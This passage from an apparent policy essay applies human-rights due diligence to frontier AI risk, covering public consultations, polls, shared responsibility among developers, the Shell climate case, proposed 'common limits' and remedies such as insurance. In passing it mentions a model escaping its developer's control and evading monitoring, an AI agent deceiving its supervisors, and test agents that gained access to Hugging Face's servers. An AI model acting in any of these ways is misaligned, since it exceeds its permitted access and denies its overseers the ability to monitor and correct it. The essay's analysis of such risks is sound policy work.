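The OECD also recognises that very large companies may run hundreds of AI systems and cannot consult on each one. It allows them to consult at a higher level and apply the lessons to individual products, keeping product-specific consultation for certain high-risk contexts. A frontier developer could hardly use this to avoid consulting on its most capable model, since the OECD's examples of high-risk uses include those that lower the barriers to biological weapons.

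### Asking the public how a model should behave

AI companies have tried to consult the general public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let 1,002 American adults propose rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they recruited a sample that matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

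Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators reduced the list to 275 by removing duplicates, hateful statements and demands that training could not meet, such as requiring the AI to report illegal activity.

To choose among the rest, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by opinion and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose one group has 900 people and the other has 100, and a statement has the support of 90% of the large group but only 10% of the small one. It has 82% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The lowest-scoring statement in the final rules scored about 0.72. A model trained on these rules showed less social bias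 than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and did as well on tests of language and mathematics. The participants had shaped how an experimental model behaved, but nobody had asked them whether Anthropic should build more powerful models.

Under the programme announced in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, with at least 500 participants per team. The company limited the grants to questions about model behaviour and did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now". According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which would bias a consultation on its dangers.

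OpenAI then ran its own exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review. Participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with them.

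Other organisers have given people more time to learn and argue. For the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups in November 2025. Participants preferred AI agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent finalises an action. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part. Executives at Meta and Cohere praised the forum, but the lab doesn't report any product decision that changed because of it.

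The same month, a university in Lausanne held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland, with a broader agenda. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to reflect the population. The volunteers were somewhat more educated and less right-wing than the other respondents, though the weighting partly corrected this. The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, and called for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. It addressed these to politicians and society at large, and no developer had agreed to follow them.

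The *Practical Framework for Meaningful Stakeholder Engagement in AI development*, by the non-profit groups ECNL and SocietyInside, calls for a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and visible impact. It is partly a response to "participation washing", meaning consultation for show. OpenAI's 2025 exercise had the most visible impact of those described here, since the company changed some of its rules for a chatbot's answers. But such rules matter much less than the decision to build or release a model that might help someone start a pandemic, and none of the companies put that decision to participants.

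### Asking whether to build it at all

Pollsters have asked Americans about that larger decision, though usually in vaguer terms. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll, reported in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), concern the pace of progress. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) tested whether people object in principle to creating AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the most relevant because the firm asked 2,000 adults whether and on what conditions anyone should develop "Superhuman AI".

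| Survey of US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Is AI advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace"? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026 | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | Would it be wrong to create AI, regardless of the potential benefits? | 49.5% disagreed |
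| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | How should Superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable, 16% through normal business or as quickly as possible |

Bryson Gillette defined superhuman AI for respondents as "AI systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents read that supporters expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. That last point may have made some respondents warier. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for restrictions on such systems. The 64% in its summary who want proof of safety include the 30% who answered "never", although the summary could be read as counting supporters of a permanent ban separately.

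Small changes in a survey question can produce quite different headlines. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That month Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of voters backed a bill that would pause development until safeguards exist and ban superintelligence. When the AI Policy Institute (2026) offered 1,007 likely voters a choice of approaches, most preferred measures for safe deployment to a ban or no rules. In Bryson Gillette's survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so at least a third must have supported both.

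These polls undermine any claim that the American public has agreed to the present course, since only 16% accepted building superhuman AI under ordinary business conditions. They don't show which policy Americans want. Even a favourable poll would be weak evidence of consent, because someone answering a general question in a few seconds knows nothing about the model a company plans to release, and her refusal would not stop the release.

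### Unanimity or a majority

If a developer could ask everyone on Earth for consent to release its model, and 99.99% agreed, about 800,000 people would still have refused. If unanimity were required, any one of them could veto the release, a problem that troubles philosophers of risk. Withholding a useful model can also lead to deaths, and nobody would have asked people to consent to withholding it.

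Letting a majority decide would avoid the veto but defeat the purpose of a right. A right to life is supposed to protect a person even when most people would gain from ignoring it. If 51% of humanity can accept a chance of death on behalf of the other 49%, the right doesn't protect the minority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a version of this concern about Collective Constitutional AI, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. One of OpenAI's grant teams saw this happen on a small scale when majority voting overrode the few people in every session who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions.

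The scoring method that Huang and colleagues used is a compromise, chosen partly to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". It can protect a minority large enough to show up as a group in the voting data, but not a lone objector or a small minority whose members disagree about most other things. The method suits a long list of possible rules, where organisers can drop a divisive statement and keep others. A decision about whether to release a model offers much less room for that.

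Indigenous peoples give or refuse consent collectively. A community decides through its own representative institutions, and one member's refusal does not necessarily block a project. A company cannot seek humanity's consent this way, because no institution has the authority to give or refuse it for everyone.

It therefore seems better to drop consent as the test for population-wide risks and use rights to limit what a majority may decide. For example, the law could forbid the release of any model that carried more than a certain risk of mass death, however popular it was, and leave choices below that limit to ordinary politics. A majority would probably still have to vote on where to set the limit. Democracies already accept this when they write rights into constitutions that later majorities cannot easily change.

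### Governments as representatives

Elected governments are the obvious candidates to set such a limit. They already do so for other dangers, and they can see classified evidence about weapons that a citizens' assembly could not. Unlike a survey, a government's decision can bind a company.

But governments and their voters can disagree about AI. Donald Trump has resisted slowing development, citing competition with China. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 67% disapprove of his handling of it. The policy can still be legitimate, because elections settle many questions at once and a government may have reasons to resist a poll. But a developer could not treat the absence of a law as evidence that voters had accepted the risk.

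Trust in representatives is also low elsewhere. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven survey rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It found that 58% of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only about 34% trusted AI companies, so distrust of politicians is not a reason to let those companies decide instead.

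Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, which together have only about a fifth of the world's population. People in Kenya or Brazil would face an engineered pandemic too, but they cannot vote in American elections, and even Chinese citizens cannot vote out their own government. The Kenyan and Brazilian governments can restrict a model within their borders, but that would not keep out a virus made with its help elsewhere.

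Reaching these people is feasible. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* covered 21 countries and 36 languages, representing 63% of the world's population. Connected by Data drew on interviews and workshops in 2024 to set out five possible designs for citizens' assemblies on AI, one of which would review AI summits and scientific reports. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that the infrastructure to ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in one week already exists. Connecting their answers to a decision is harder. A government outside the host countries could at least ask developers to consult its health ministry, and developers that took due diligence seriously would do so without being asked.

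### Equal exposure, unequal vulnerability

A danger to everyone can harm some groups sooner or more severely than others, so the argument's assumption so far that there is no particular group to consult is only partly true. Nearly everyone might be exposed to an engineered virus, but nurses would meet infected patients first, and older people might be more likely to die. People in poorer countries might wait longest for a vaccine. In a long power cut, people who depend on ventilators or dialysis at home could die within days, while many others would be cold and inconvenienced.

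Under the commentary on Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles, companies should pay special attention to groups at heightened risk of vulnerability or marginalisation. The OECD also asks companies to prioritise the people most likely to be affected and to make special efforts to reach the most vulnerable. A developer assessing the risk of a pandemic could therefore start by consulting nurses' unions, patients' groups and health ministries in countries with few hospital beds.

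These groups could supply facts that a biosecurity expert might miss. A nurses' union might know that hospitals have only a few weeks' supply of protective equipment. A health ministry might explain that its laboratories could not identify an unfamiliar pathogen without help from abroad. The developer could respond by warning health authorities before a release, paying for better disease surveillance or delaying access to the riskiest functions.

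Consulting the most vulnerable people does not solve the consent problem, because a nurse has no more authority than anyone else to accept a risk for her neighbours. It also helps little with the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, because it is hard to predict who would suffer first, and differences in vulnerability would not matter in a catastrophe that killed everyone. For that risk, a developer has to rely mostly on experts and the wider public.

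### Consulting people about a secret

Even if a developer knows whom to consult, it may be unwilling to tell them much. The OECD's test requires complete information before major decisions, but companies treat unreleased models as trade secrets. Full publication could also help attackers.

Both standards allow for secrecy. The OECD accepts that commercial confidentiality can legitimately limit some disclosure, but it still expects companies to make good-faith efforts to engage. Under Principle 21, a company's communications should not endanger the people affected, which would justify withholding a recipe for a pathogen but not hiding that the danger exists. A developer could announce that its model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, describe its safeguards in general terms and ask people whether they thought those safeguards were enough.

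A company could show detailed test results to a small panel under a confidentiality agreement. The OECD suggests letting some stakeholders take part in tests or review them, while taking account of business secrets. Independent audits could serve a similar purpose. However, the public would have to trust panel members it cannot question. In the Swiss survey, only 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies to handle AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities. A panel chosen by a university or a public body would therefore be more credible than one chosen by the developer.

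A company also has to decide when to consult. The OECD tells companies to consider risks during development, including model theft and misuse by insiders, so the first major decision may come long before release. If a model could escape control while only the company's staff were using it, a consultation just before the public launch would be too late.

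## Who is responsible when many companies create the risk together?

An AI developer controls only its own models. A pandemic or a loss of control over AI might result from the work of several companies, and each could blame the others. Under both standards, a company's responsibility for shared harm depends on how it is involved in that harm.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

In its AI guidance, the OECD illustrates the three forms of involvement with imaginary companies:

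- **Causing:** Company V trains a model on its users' private data without properly informing them, and the model leaks the data.
- **Contributing:** Company X sells software that watches workers for signs such as frequent complaints about their employer. A customer with a record of union-busting uses it to dismiss people it suspects of organising a union.
- **Directly linked:** Company Y trains a system to detect skin cancer, using images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from labelling them. If Y keeps buying and does nothing, its link may turn into a contribution.

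Company X contributes to the harm because its product was likely to cause harm when used as intended, lacked sufficient safeguards and went to a customer with a bad record. In a variation, X gives the same software to a university for a study of productivity, but the university secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. Here X does not contribute, because the stated purpose was harmless and nothing suggested the university was a risky customer.

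All these scenarios have known victims, so an investigator can start with the dismissed worker, for example, and trace the harm back to X. A population-wide risk has no known victim to start from, so a developer has to ask how it would be involved if the catastrophe happened.

If a developer's model escaped from its computers and nobody could regain control, the developer would have caused the harm. Misuse is harder to classify. It resembles the university case, because a general-purpose model has harmless intended uses and a terrorist with an ordinary account may look like any other customer. But the OECD also associates involvement with unmitigated risks in a product's design. A developer would probably be contributing to the harm if its tests showed that its model could coach a novice through making a pathogen and it released the model without safeguards. If an attacker evaded strong safeguards,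 the developer could more plausibly say it was only linked to the harm.

The third category, direct linkage, requires a business relationship, and it is unclear whether a developer has one with a stranger who downloads its model's weights for free. Contribution does not require such a relationship, so it is the better test for models with downloadable weights.

The OECD requires a contribution to be substantial, which excludes anything "minor or trivial", but does not explain how to measure this. Suppose 100 developers each add an independent 0.05% chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. Each developer accounts for only a hundredth of the total chance of about 4.9%, which sounds minor, but adds about 500 expected deaths. It seems better to judge a contribution by its absolute size, because a company's share shrinks whenever another company adds to the risk, even if its own models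 are as dangerous as before.

### Five developers

Suppose five developers each add an independent 1% chance of the same catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes it is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so the total risk is about 4.9%. How much one developer reduces that risk by stopping depends on what the other four do.

| What happens | Risk from each remaining developer | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
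| All five continue | 1% | 4.9% |
| One stops and the others carry on as before | 1% | 3.9% |
| One stops and the others take over its work | 1.25% | 4.9% |
| One stops and the others also become more careless | 1.5% | 5.9% |

The last row is the usual argument for a cautious company to keep competing, and Anthropic has defended its own work on frontier AI in roughly these terms. The argument depends on the company really being more cautious than whoever would replace it.

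The five developers create the total risk together, but any one of them could cause the catastrophe alone. Under the ordinary tests, each is therefore responsible for its own 1% risk, whatever the other four do. Responsibility is more of a joint matter if an attacker uses one developer's model to plan and another's to write software, because the harm then needs both.

Competition may also connect the companies, because a developer that releases a stronger model pressures its rivals to shorten their testing. But ordinary competition probably only creates the general conditions for harm, which the OECD does not count as a contribution.

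The risks might not be independent either. If all five developers rely on the same safety technique and it has a hidden flaw, their models may all fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, where the models either all fail or all work, the total risk is 1% rather than 4.9%, and it stays at 1% when one developer stops, even if no other company takes its place. The catastrophe is then overdetermined, meaning that fewer companies would be enough to create the same danger.

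### "Someone else would do it"

Many people in the industry believe that stopping alone would achieve little. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) that executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow by themselves. A developer could use this to argue that it is not responsible for the total risk, because the risk would be the same without it.

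Derek Parfit gives a well-known reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made him worse off, since he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to say that nobody wronged him. Parfit holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. He limits the responsible group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the overdetermined version of the example, that group is all five developers. It would exclude a sixth company whose model was too weak to add any danger, much as the OECD excludes trivial contributions.

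Parfit's reply explains who is to blame after a catastrophe, but it is less helpful to a developer deciding what to do today if it expects its rivals to continue regardless.

Shelly Kagan addresses that decision in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). In his example, a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Only one customer in 25 triggers an order, but that order is for 25 chickens, so each purchase leads on average to the death of one chicken. Kagan argues that a small chance of making a large difference can be reason enough not to act.

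The same reasoning applies to a developer that is unsure about its rivals. Suppose it thinks there is a 95% chance that they would fill the gap completely and a 5% chance that they would not fill it at all. On average, stopping lowers the total risk by 5% of 0.96 percentage points, or about 0.05 points. With a million lives at stake, that is about 480 expected deaths. But the calculation can also favour staying if the developer's departure might make its rivals careless, as in the last row of the table. If there were another 5% chance of that, the two effects would almost exactly cancel.

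Julia Nefsky doubts that every collective harm works like the butcher's orders. Her 2011 reply to Kagan argues that there may be no individual act that triggers the harm, in which case the expected difference from one act can be zero. *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) argues that an act can still help to bring about a result without being decisive. This depends on whether, at the time, the result might still fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. On this view, a developer that holds back helps to slow the race as long as it is still open whether enough others will join it. If the others have already made it certain that they won't, its restraint no longer helps in this sense.

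Nefsky's account seems the most useful of the three here, because nobody knows yet how the other developers would respond. In any case, the defence applies only to stopping. A developer that stays and halves its own risk to 0.5% lowers the total to about 4.4% and leaves no customers for a rival to pick up. The OECD doesn't allow this kind of defence. It says each company should do its part, and one company's responsibility "should not be shifted to others".

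### Shell's share of climate change

The most relevant court case about one company's part in a global harm is *Milieudefensie v. Shell*. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, and its co-claimants sued Shell over its contribution to climate change. In 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), the court found that those emissions posed a "very serious threat" to people in the Netherlands.

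The order also covered emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, although for those Shell only had to make its best efforts. The judges based the order on the general duty of care in Dutch law, and used human rights and the UN Guiding Principles to work out what that duty required. Shell argued that competitors would replace its oil and gas. The court was not persuaded, and held that Shell had to do its part even though it could not solve the problem alone.

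In November 2024 an appeal court overturned the order. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions but could not determine a precise percentage (Insurance Journal, 2026). Scientists had estimated how much the whole world needed to cut emissions, but the judges found no agreed way to turn that into a figure for one oil company. They also partly accepted the argument about competitors. Shell could have met a target for its customers' emissions by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, but someone else would then have sold it.

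The case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. It was billed as the first time any country's top court would consider a company's responsibility to curb such emissions (Clark, *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell's duty to slash emissions*, 2026). Milieudefensie (2026) wants the 45% target restored, arguing that people need a specific figure to protect them. Shell has brought a cross-appeal and considers a binding target ineffective and counter-productive (AFP, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026). The Supreme Court checks only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their reasoning adequately. Chambers expects an adviser's opinion by early 2027 and a judgment in the second or third quarter of that year (*Climate Change Regulation 2026*, 2026).

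Both lower courts accepted that a company can have a duty to reduce its part of a danger that it did not create alone and cannot end alone, which is the most useful part of the case for AI developers. Judges may also look beyond a company's own premises to how customers use its products. A Paris court took a similar view on 25 June 2026, when it ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from the oil and gas its customers burn (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*).

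AI risk has no unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide, so the climate science does not carry over. If judges could not choose a percentage for Shell, they would have even less basis for ordering a developer to cut its share of catastrophic risk by 45%. But they might not need a number. A court could order a developer to test for particular abilities before release or to secure its model weights, and could check whether it had done so. However, the legal basis for the Shell case is specific to the Netherlands, and courts elsewhere may interpret their own duty of care more narrowly.

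### Leverage and control points

Under human-rights due diligence, a company that cannot prevent a harm alone should use its leverage and, if it has too little, build more. For an AI developer, this works best with customers, because it can write conditions into their contracts, restrict risky features, or withdraw the updates and servers that a misused system needs to run. It has much less leverage over other developers, because it sells them nothing and has no contract with them to cancel.

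The OECD suggests that companies work together through industry associations, develop shared safety standards and ask governments to act. A developer can also slow down on its own. The OECD suggests that it consider training a smaller or weaker model if it is not confident that it can train a safe one at the planned scale.

The OECD also recommends concentrating due diligence on "control points". These are places in a supply chain where relatively few companies deal with many others and where regulation or audits already exist or soon will. Its AI examples are semiconductor manufacturers, foundation models (general-purpose models that others build products on) and very large online platforms. A hospital that buys a scheduling tool cannot inspect every company behind it, but it can check whether the developer of the underlying model does proper due diligence. Chipmakers and investors also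 have leverage over developers, and the OECD suggests that investors file shareholder resolutions or, as a last resort, sell their stakes.

Control points make companies easier to check but not easier to influence. The OECD acknowledges that there are only a few developers of general-purpose AI and that customers may find it difficult or impossible to leave them. A hospital that discovers its developer's safety work is poor might have no better developer to switch to. If most developers are careless in the same way, checking each one separately will not slow the race between them.

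### Can competitors agree to slow down?

All this joint action must comply with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back output or improvements. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services had sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that an agreed slowdown gives paying customers less for their money. They do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

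Under that distinction, a developer keeps its individual duties. Competition law doesn't stop it from delaying a model it considers dangerous, so the lawsuit doesn't excuse a hasty release. But the lawsuit does threaten the kind of agreement that would keep rivals from releasing similar models during the delay.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration sees this as an attempt to keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The companies may not need an exemption. Miller, a lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An agreement to share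 test methods looks fairly safe under antitrust law. A joint limit on model capability is riskier because the companies compete on capability.

### The proposal for common limits

OpenAI proposed such a ceiling in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible milestone for moving past these limits is a new monitoring method to replace the current one, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning.

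The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token (a word or part of one) as if choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the loss uses natural logarithms.

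On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They argue that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind, and mention that OpenAI's pause in September came at "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

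In its reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic published its own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. According to Kaplan's figures, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

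Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

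Scores may not be comparable even when companies report them honestly. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. This is probably the easiest fault to correct. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily test every company on a shared set of texts.

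Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating, and give a deliberately silly example. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing one. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and would need to read a company's training code and data to look for it. They also fear that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and that a company that later broke the agreement could use those methods to advance very quickly. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

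A common limit would help most if all five developers accepted it, since none would be left to do what the others had agreed not to do. Due diligence can lead a developer to propose such a limit and keep to it, but it cannot make a rival accept it. Kaplan describes each company adopting the limits individually, which sounds more like separate decisions than a pact. The subscribers' lawsuit tests how much that distinction matters, because the agreement it alleges consists largely of public statements that the companies' leaders made on the same day.

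## What can remedy mean when the harm cannot be repaired?

When due diligence has not stopped a company from causing or contributing to harm, Principle 22 calls for remedy through a legitimate process. The official commentary, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 22*, lists a complaints procedure run by the company itself as one option.

Under the United Nations' Principle 31, such procedures must be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent and compatible with human rights, and companies should learn from the complaints. A company-run procedure should also be based on dialogue with the people it serves. Villagers near a factory, for example, should know where to complain and how long an answer will take, and the company that runs the factory should not be the final judge of complaints against itself.

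These criteria concern the procedure more than the result. In a 2017 report on remedy, the United Nations noted that the Principles list them without explaining what an effective remedy is. The OECD's AI guidance is more definite. Its Step 6 aims to restore people, where possible, to the situation they would be in had the harm not occurred, with a remedy proportionate to the harm's significance and scale. But Step 6 covers only actual impacts, so a company owes no remedy under it for a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

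### Five forms of remedy and two disasters

The OECD lists five forms of remedy, which a company can combine. The table applies them to an engineered pandemic that kills a million people and leaves many millions sick or bereaved, and to a catastrophe that kills everyone.

| Form of remedy | Pandemic with millions of survivors | Catastrophe with no survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution: restoring people's earlier position | Can return some jobs and homes, but not lives or lost health | Nobody to restore |
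| Compensation: paying for losses | Possible, but the bill may far exceed the company's assets | Nobody to pay or collect |
| Rehabilitation: medical, psychological, legal and social help | Possible if hospitals and other services still work | Nobody to treat |
| Satisfaction: acknowledgement, apologies, punishment, memorials | Possible if investigators can trace the cause | Nobody to apologise or hear it |
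| Guarantees of non-repetition: ending the system, court orders, new policies | Possible, and valuable to survivors | Nothing left to protect |

Loss of control over AI could also leave survivors. Restitution would then mean regaining control, which may be impossible. If so, ending the system, one of the OECD's examples of a guarantee of non-repetition, would be impossible too. Survivors could still receive medical care or an apology, but the harm would continue.

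### Inadequate and impossible remedies

Due diligence can apply even to irreparable harm. When a factory boiler explodes and kills a worker, nothing can restore her life, but the factory still had a duty to inspect the boiler. Some remedy is also possible, though it is inadequate. Her family can claim money, a court can establish what happened, and the factory can replace its other boilers.

A remedy can be possible even when it is badly inadequate. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, Union Carbide paid $470 million in a settlement with the Indian government. Divided among more than half a million claimants, that was less than $1,000 each. The settlement was poor, but there was still a company to pay it, a government to negotiate it and a court to approve it.

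A catastrophe could leave the claimants dead, the courts no longer working and the company gone or insolvent. Every remedy is impossible only if nobody survives, but insolvency is a problem even in much smaller disasters.

Insolvency also weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the developer with the 0.1% risk of a pandemic is worth $100 billion. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, so the public's expected loss is $10 billion. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would reduce the public's expected loss by $5 billion but the developer's by only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

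### Insurance and the nuclear model

A law could require developers to carry insurance, so that victims can be compensated even if the company fails. The insurer would have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless developers more. This could work well for moderate harms, such as damage to a hospital's records by an AI agent.

Insurance works less well for a $10 trillion disaster. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together hold less than $1 trillion in capital. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. And they have no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because they would never have to pay a claim for it. A government that wanted developers to pay for that risk would have to charge them itself.

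The nuclear industry has a more elaborate arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which the United States passed in 1957 and has extended to 2065, money for the victims of a reactor accident comes in layers:

- The operator of a large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance.
- If that runs out, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its large reactors, including a surcharge for claims and legal costs. With about 95 reactors, this raises the total to roughly $16 billion.
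- Above that, operators owe nothing more, and the Act commits Congress to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public.

The second layer is the most interesting for AI. Each operator may have to pay for an accident at someone else's plant, so it has a reason to care how safely the others run theirs. AI developers have little leverage over one another, and a shared pool might give them some. But their contributions would have to be much larger. Five developers would each have to pledge about $3.2 billion to match the nuclear total.

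Even then, $16 billion would cover only 0.16% of the imagined pandemic's cost, or $16,000 for each death. Price-Anderson's critics also regard its cap as a subsidy, because operators do not pay for damage above it. Removing the cap helps only if the company can pay more than the capped amount. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but it required TEPCO to have only ¥120 billion of cover for its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the Japanese state had to rescue the company.

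A government backstop is useful when a disaster strikes one region and the rest of the country can pay. In a population-wide disaster, the taxpayers are also the victims, so the government would be compensating people with their own money. A promise from Congress would also have doubtful value for a bereaved family in Kenya.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the fact that no court can collect damages for a harm too large to insure. But a dangerous system might first cause a smaller harm, for which a court can order payment. Weil would let the court add punitive damages in that case, based on the uninsurable risk the developer took.

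The developer in the pandemic example imposes an expected cost of $10 billion. Suppose there is a 5% chance that its system causes a smaller, related accident that reaches court. To make the developer's expected payment equal the expected cost, the court would have to award $10 billion ÷ 0.05 = $200 billion, and more if such an accident were less likely.

Weil would award these punitive damages only for some accidents, and the awards would be highest when the precautions that could have prevented the smaller harm would also have greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that deceives its supervisors and injures a few people is a stronger case for such damages than a self-driving car that misjudges a bend. He would also hold developers liable without proof of carelessness, drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and require insurance that increases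 with a model's dangerous capabilities.

The proposal improves on ordinary liability by giving the developer a financial reason to prevent a disaster for which nobody could sue it. But the $200 billion award would bankrupt the $100 billion developer, so insolvency is still a problem, though on a smaller scale. The amount also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. With the earlier pandemic estimate of 0.006% to 1.6%, the award would be between about $12 billion and $3.2 trillion.

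American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the case. Weil's supporters can point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses. But that case concerned a fraudulent claim to oil and gas rights, and courts would have to extend it very far to allow damages based on the value of a million lives.

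A catastrophe may also come without warning. A loss of control might begin with a system that behaves well until no one can stop it. If near misses are expensive, developers have a reason to hide them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The harm was limited and mostly repairable, so the case gives some idea of what remedy for a precursor looks like.

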